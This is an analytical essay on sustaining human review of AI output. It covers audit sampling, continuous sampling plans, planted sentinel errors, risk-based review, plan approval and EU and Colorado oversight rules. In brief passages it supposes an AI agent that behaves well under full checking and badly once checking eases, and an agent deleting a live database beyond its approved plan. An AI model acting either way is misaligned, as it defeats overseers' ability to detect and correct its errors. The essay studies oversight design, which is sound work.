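Software has weakened the original reason for audit sampling, which was that examining everything took too long. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that search all of a company's accounting entries or sales for unusual patterns. In the 2023 sampling review, one firm told the FRC that it expected sampling to become a "last resort" for some kinds of evidence. Other firms were more cautious, partly because some clients' data isn't good enough for these tools.

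Testing every entry with software creates a different problem, because people must review the entries it flags, called exceptions. Suppose a company has ten million entries, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the software flags 1% of all entries, or 100,000, including 900 of the wrong ones. Fewer than one in 100 exceptions is then a real error. At ten minutes each, reviewing the exceptions would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people, compared with about 50 hours for a random sample of 299 entries.

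Auditors could flag fewer entries, sample the exceptions, or clear them very quickly. Clearing them quickly could easily turn into review in name only, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. The FRC's reviews don't report how many exceptions these tools produce, so it's unclear how close firms are to this point.

In March 2026 the FRC published what PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and AI agents. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves the amount of human review to professional judgement and gives two examples with very different answers:

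- An AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor must still read the minutes.
- An AI tool scores every sales contract for risk, and auditors test those above a threshold. They don't have to check the tool's rating of each contract, only whether the overall result fits what they know about the company.

In the contract example, people review only some of the contracts, which the AI selects by risk. This approach relies on testing the tool before use and on auditors noticing any sign, while they examine the high-risk contracts, that the others are riskier than expected. It doesn't include a random sample of the contracts the tool rated low-risk, although the firm may get evidence about them from other procedures. If auditors checked a random 59 of those contracts and found no errors, that would be enough to rule out an error rate of 5% among them. The FRC cautions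 that its examples may not show the best approach.

In its 2025 review, the FRC found that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so for licensing. The FRC collected the evidence in 2024, so firms may have improved since.

According to PQ Magazine, the FRC stressed that its 2026 guidance wasn't a response to any quality problems it had identified. This offers little reassurance if firms weren't measuring quality. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) confirms that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain accountable for how they use AI and for the quality of the result.

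*How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), quotes a critic, Clark, who was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". But the FRC guidance mentions it in several places, mostly as a reminder to be careful. It doesn't explain how a firm could tell whether its auditors had stopped questioning the AI.

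### Why auditors kept a sample

Under AS 2315, a PCAOB auditing standard, auditors must use the errors they find in a sample to estimate the total error in all the items it was drawn from. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and estimates $60,000 for all 1,000. If that estimate is close to or above what the auditor can tolerate, they may do more work. The Zapata ruling doesn't mention the bank using its random 1% sample in this way.

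Outside inspection helps to stop the sample from shrinking. FRC inspectors found that audit teams often overestimated how much evidence they had from other work. The FRC said the teams tested too few items in most of these cases and too many in only two. In the US, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) suggest in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* that inspections and other reforms of the early 2000s may have changed how much the largest firms sample.

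The way firms combine evidence can also make a sample seem more reliable than it is. An example in the FRC's sampling review adds 60% confidence from testing controls to 30% from sampling to reach the required 90%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, there is a 28% chance (0.4 × 0.7) that both miss a serious error, so the combined confidence is 72%. Reaching 90% would take about four times as many sampled items.

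Inspectors can count the items in a sample much more easily than they can judge how carefully someone read them. Rules can also keep a practice going after people have forgotten the reasons for it. The FRC noted that some firms at first struggled to explain how they had derived their sampling methods from statistical models, sometimes decades earlier.

Liability probably matters too. The AICPA guide warns accountants that they may have to justify departing from it if someone challenges their work. But liability alone didn't keep banks examining signatures. They are ordinarily liable for paying forged cheques, yet many found it cheaper to cover a few small forgeries than to look for them. By contrast, an auditor who misses a serious error may face claims from investors who relied on the accounts as a whole.

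It's hard to tell which of these influences mattered most. Auditors were sampling long before the profession had a sampling standard, so standards and inspections can't explain why the practice began, though they may explain why it lasted. Standards that bind every firm also stop any one firm from undercutting its rivals by checking nothing, as some brokers did when they offered trading without checks.

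Auditors also sell checking, whereas banks sell payments and treat checking as a cost. A company that reviews its own AI output is usually in the bank's position, because it pays for the review and keeps the savings if it stops. Its position is more like an auditor's when a customer or regulator demands evidence of its error rate.

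## Designs that keep partial review affordable

A company that reviews its own AI output can cut the review budget at any time, so partial review lasts only if it stays cheap and keeps finding errors. The designs below address different reasons companies give it up, such as an error rate that looks safe or reviewers who have stopped reading. Several have been used longer in factories and airports than with AI.

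### Sampling that tightens after a fault

Under the all-or-none rule, a firm stops reviewing once errors are rare enough, and may then not notice when they become common again. In 1943 the American quality engineer Harold Dodge published CSP-1, a plan for production lines that avoids this problem by tying the amount of inspection to what inspectors find. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, describes how it works. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row (i) are good, then checks only a fraction of the items (f). After finding a fault, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

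Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average coverage when the error rate, p, is stable:

average coverage = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

This formula assumes that inspectors catch every fault. If they catch only a share d, the plan responds only to the faults they find, so d × p replaces p. The table shows the average coverage when f is 5% and i is 100.

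| AI's error rate | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 13% | 11% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 76% | 7.3% |

With perfect reviewers, coverage rises from about 5% to 90% without any decision by a manager. The faulty items that get through average at most about 1.5% of output. That share peaks when the AI's error rate is about 2.5%, because above that rate the extra checking catches more faults than the higher error rate adds.

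In the running example, a review costs $2, an escaped error costs $100 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. At an error rate of 1%, this plan costs the firm about $1,260 a day more than no review. If an update raises the rate to 6%, the plan saves about $24,600 a day. It therefore saves money overall if the rate is 6% on more than about one day in 20. Hryniewicz notes that sampling saves money only when the error rate varies around the break-even point. That is plausible for an AI system that its vendor keeps updating.

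Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single fault the plan's weakest point. At an error rate of 1% and 10,000 items a day, reviewers would have to switch to full checking four or five times a day, for about 170 items each time. Few firms could staff that. Dodge and a colleague later proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second fault turns up among the next k sampled items. If k is 100 and the error rate is 0.1%, about nine in ten isolated faults would not trigger full checking, but this version protects less well against a sudden deterioration. Multi-level plans change coverage in smaller steps, such as from all items to half and then a quarter, and a fault moves the inspector back one step.

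The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. If reviewers catch only 8% of errors, coverage barely changes when the error rate rises fiftyfold, and managers could easily mistake the low coverage for a sign of good output.

The 1.5% limit also depends on a stable error rate. Derman, Johns and Lieberman studied such plans without that assumption in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. A formula in Hryniewicz's review implies that about 16% of items could be faulty and get through if the error rate changed at the worst possible moments. Critics call this case unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector, but it is less far-fetched for an AI agent that behaves well while people check everything and badly once they check less.

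### Planting errors and paying people to find them

Sentinel items counter the loss of attention that would defeat CSP-1, and they also measure it. In the payment scheme of Yin and colleagues, each task has a small probability, ρ, of being a sentinel. The firm then shows the reviewer an AI output that it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus, b, if the reviewer corrects it. A rational reviewer increases their effort, e, until:

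ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is how much the reviewer values the extra chance of a bonus from slightly more effort. It depends on how much they value the money, μ(b), and how much the detection rate rises with effort, q′(e). The right side is the burden of that extra effort. The AI's error rate appears on neither side, so the incentive stays the same however accurate the AI becomes, and the theorems about accuracy pay don't apply to this scheme.

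Suppose again that careful checking takes effort worth $2 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of items are sentinels, a bonus of $125 for each one caught is enough, because 0.02 × 0.8 × $125 = $2. The firm pays about $2 per item on average, whether the AI errs once in 40 items or once in 40,000. At an error rate of 0.25%, an accuracy bonus would have to be $1,000, and the firm would pay it on almost every item. But checking an item at that error rate still prevents only 20 cents of damage on average. Sentinels make careful review affordable, but they don't make it worthwhile for items that are nearly always right, so they work best on items that a firm already has a reason to review.

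In Yin and colleagues' experiments with simulated reviewers, combining sentinels with selective sampling cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data.

Airports have used planted errors to test screeners. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Its use shows that planting errors is practical in a busy workplace, but is weaker evidence that it helps screeners find more real bombs, because real bombs are too rare to count.

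The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the sentinels. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes planted objects that look fake, such as one that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above a laptop. Errors planted in AI text could be just as obvious. If reviewers spotted nine in ten of them at a glance and skimmed everything else, their measured detection rate would be at least 90% even though they missed nearly all the real errors.

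Yin and colleagues suggest reusing AI mistakes that people have already corrected as sentinels. These look natural, but a firm may not have many. It can make as many more as it needs by altering correct outputs, provided the changes resemble the AI's usual mistakes. Yin and colleagues also argue that the incentive remains even if reviewers suspect some items are sentinels, as long as they can't be certain which ones. Recognizing sentinels also matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding an error takes most of the effort.

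Even well-hidden sentinels measure only some kinds of detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests testing reviewers of AI-produced research with planted mistakes such as a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test. It cautions that the results don't apply to kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

A firm also needs many sentinels to judge one reviewer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data over time and using a large, representative library of threats. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 sentinels, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

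A reviewer who secretly hands the work to another AI model might catch most of the sentinels and could still earn the bonuses, but the firm would be paying human wages for an automated check. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Selecting by risk and sampling the rest

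Sorting items by risk can keep review worthwhile for some when the average error rate is too low to justify reviewing all of them. The MASAI breast screening trial used this design, assigning a second human reader only to the riskiest scans.

The saving depends on how well the cases a system is unsure about match its actual errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system was presumably better at identifying which cases needed review. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could pay for a third more review.

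A random sample of the "safe" group can expose items the system has wrongly labelled, but only if it's large enough. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model helped establish the correct answers for data from clinical trial plans. Two experts reviewed the 40 answers the model was least confident about and confirmed 35. They also reviewed a random sample of 24 other answers and confirmed them all.

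From this, the paper estimates that its answers are about as accurate as those from two people working independently. But by the 3/n rule from auditing, finding no errors in 24 items rules out only error rates above about 12%. The experts disagreed with 12.5% of the least confident answers, so the sample is too small to show that the confident answers were much better.

How a firm should divide its reviews between risk groups depends on whether it wants to catch errors or measure them. To catch as many as possible, it should review the riskiest items first. Yin and colleagues find that, to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the firm should make the chance of reviewing an item proportional to the square root of its expected error. A group with ten times the error rate is then reviewed at only about three times the rate.

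The firm in the threshold argument has 5,000 low-risk items with an error rate of 0.6%, 3,000 medium-risk items at 3% and 2,000 high-risk items at 6%. If it can review 600 items, it will catch the most errors by taking all 600 from the high-risk class. To get the best estimate of its overall error rate, it should instead review about 210 high-risk items, 223 medium-risk items and 166 low-risk items. A firm that reviews only to catch errors will learn almost nothing about the low- and medium-risk classes, which make up 80% of its output.

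An AI judge that rates every item can reduce the number of human reviews needed for such an estimate. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), this works even if the judge agrees only modestly with people. As a rule of thumb, if the AI ratings explain 40% of the variation in human ratings, a firm needs about 40% fewer human reviews. But the method treats the human ratings as correct, so it can't correct the errors of careless reviewers.

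Reviewers who see the AI's answer may make the same mistake as the AI. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study checks by people and AI models that share a bias, for example towards the longer of two answers. They prove that a system that treats repeated approvals as independent evidence can become almost certain of a wrong answer. Under some conditions, more checks can't help, but asking someone for a fresh answer can.

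In simulations with this kind of bias, their method reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a simpler method. The gain is small, but the idea is useful for the "safe" group, where a firm could have people do some of the sampled tasks without seeing the AI's answer. This costs more per item, but that matters less when the sample is only a few hundred items.

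### Approving plans instead of single steps

Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions counters fatigue. Someone with ten minutes for oversight can give 15 seconds to each of 40 permission requests or all ten minutes to one plan. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code seem to support this, since users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

These two rates aren't directly comparable. Most commands are harmless, but a plan combines many choices, so the user has more to dislike. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to revise it before work begins, while rejecting a command interrupts a task. People who use plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks.

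The rates also count different things. Suppose a session has one plan and 16 permission requests, and each request independently has a 3% chance of rejection. The chance that the user rejects at least one request is 39%, the same as for the plan. With 40 requests, it is 70%.

Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions people catch. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted a dangerous command only in permission requests. A better comparison would show half of the users a dangerous step in a plan and the other half the same step in a request. The experiment also suggests that fewer requests alone aren't enough, because testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

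An approved plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. For example, an agent with approval to delete unused test databases may delete a live one by mistake. Plan approval therefore works better alongside hard blocks like those in trading, which stop the most harmful actions whatever the plan allows. Similarly, Anthropic designed Claude Code's AI reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

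Many organisations also limit how many steps an agent can run before a person steps in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of AI systems in use, in which 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Making each check cheaper

The most direct answer to the threshold argument is to lower the per-item review cost. In a model by Lijo, this also improves quality, which a more accurate AI may not do. A reviewer searches a draft for a fault that takes κ minutes on average to find. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. To minimise the total time, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance of an undetected fault falls to:

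κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft still has a fault falls to about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate then falls from 10% to 2%, checking time falls from about 12 minutes to 4, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with a fault. If the error rate stays at 10% and a better interface halves κ, checking takes about 8 minutes and only 0.42% of drafts go out with a fault. The model optimistically assumes that reviewers know the error rate and choose their checking time sensibly.

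It is hard to build an interface that helps people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web, with 12 people in each. The agent's existing display listed its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task in the first study was to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and people using this display ended up with a wrong answer in ten of 12 completed attempts.

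The second study tried three simpler displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often defended a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. They did best with a list of the task's requirements. The third study tested an interface that listed requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The table shows the results.

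| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new display saved about 40 seconds per error caught, but people caught no more errors with it and were more confident when they missed one. The researchers suggest that green check marks may have contributed, because the display also showed them for requirements that the agent had wrongly classified as met.

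The study had only 12 people, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in detection. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because reviewers who trust an AI too much check less. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

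Choosing the right reviewer may save more time than redesigning the screen. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende uses AI to write short versions of finished stories. An editor there estimates that the reporter who wrote the story can check the short version in a few seconds to a couple of minutes. A second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes.

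The check is quick because the reporter already knows what the story says. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model also checks suggested headlines and other details before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, that model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system.

These are estimates from people who run the systems, and nobody measured how many errors the reporters miss. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund his research centre. At the slow end of the estimates, the two checks take about four minutes, so the newspaper may save no time on some stories. The design also depends on a person having done the original work. Bergens Tidende doesn't currently let AI write its stories. If it did, no reporter would know the material well enough to check it in seconds.

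### Limiting output to what people can review

Faster checks don't help for long if AI output grows even faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. One response is to make the AI wait so that its output stays below reviewers' capacity. In the queue example from the threshold argument, limiting output to 90% of capacity keeps the average time for waiting and review to about an hour, compared with ten hours at 99%.

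This kind of limit costs the firm the value of the work it holds back. Suppose an item is worth $20, an escaped error costs $100 and the error rate is 5%. Releasing an item without review earns the firm $15 on average, while holding it back earns nothing. If the other figures stay the same, holding it back is better only if the error rate is above 20% or an error costs more than $400. A firm therefore has good reason to lift the limit for routine work and keep it only where an error could do great harm.

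A legal limit on review time is harder to lift. In the EU, airport screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to prevent a decline in performance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that many airports would find longer periods practical, and that little is known about how performance changes over time. Regulators would face the same difficulty in setting a limit for people who review AI output.

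Firms also need spare reviewers for when something goes wrong. Under CSP-1, a firm with 10,000 items a day normally reviews about 500, but a fault could require it to review all of them. If it has trained enough people for only 2,000, it must hold back the rest or release them unreviewed. Hryniewicz describes a US military standard for such plans that limited full checking to a set number of items, after which inspection stopped and the manufacturer had to correct the process. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the firm would switch the system off until someone had fixed it.

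A reserve of reviewers has to stay skilled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* adds that better automated checks make human checking skill less valuable, so people have less economic reason to acquire it.

A firm could have its reserve practise on sentinel items and do some of the work without AI. If 20 people each spent half a day a week on this, it would take as much time as two full-time jobs. It's unclear whether that would be enough, because the model of skill loss described earlier suggests that people may need far more practice when the AI rarely fails.

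### Legal minimums

A firm can abandon any of these designs when money is short, unless the law requires it to keep them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. An amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). McClune complains that nobody explains exactly how to oversee these systems or who should do it.

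*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for organisations, including whether the interface reduces automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct a ranking. These are sensible questions, but a company could answer yes to all three without knowing how many errors its overseers catch.

Another part of the Act gives publishers a direct reason to claim that they have reviewed a text. Since August 2026, organisations have had to disclose when AI generated a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) explains that this requirement doesn't apply if the text received substantive human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. A publisher that wants to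 avoid the label could read each text carefully or merely record that someone did, and readers couldn't tell which.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some human involvement at a later stage, when a user complains about a moderation decision. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone and must have qualified staff supervise the process. The staffing is affordable because the work grows with the number of complaints, not the number of posts. At YouTube in 2020, appeals came to less than 3% of removals. But supervision doesn't necessarily mean that a person reads each complaint closely, and the rule doesn't help people who never complain.

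Colorado has gone furthest in requiring proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026 for a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. If an employer looks at an AI tool's score or ranking of a job applicant before deciding, the rules presume that the tool's result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so.

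If the employer can't rebut the presumption, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review. The employer must complete that review within 45 days, without AI assistance.

These rules are much harder to satisfy with a signature alone. An employer couldn't plausibly claim that its reviewers had enough time for a real review if its logs showed 1.2 seconds per decision, as Cigna's documents reportedly did. But an employer can support its case by showing that it sometimes rejected the AI's recommendations, so a manager could overrule a few borderline ones just to create a record. The rules are also not yet final, and a court has put enforcement on hold while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

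All of these provisions can improve the conditions for careful review, and Colorado's rules also discourage organisations from pretending to review. None requires organisations to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch. A law could require them to plant errors and report how many their reviewers find. An outside body would have to choose the errors, because an organisation that chose its own could make them easy to find.
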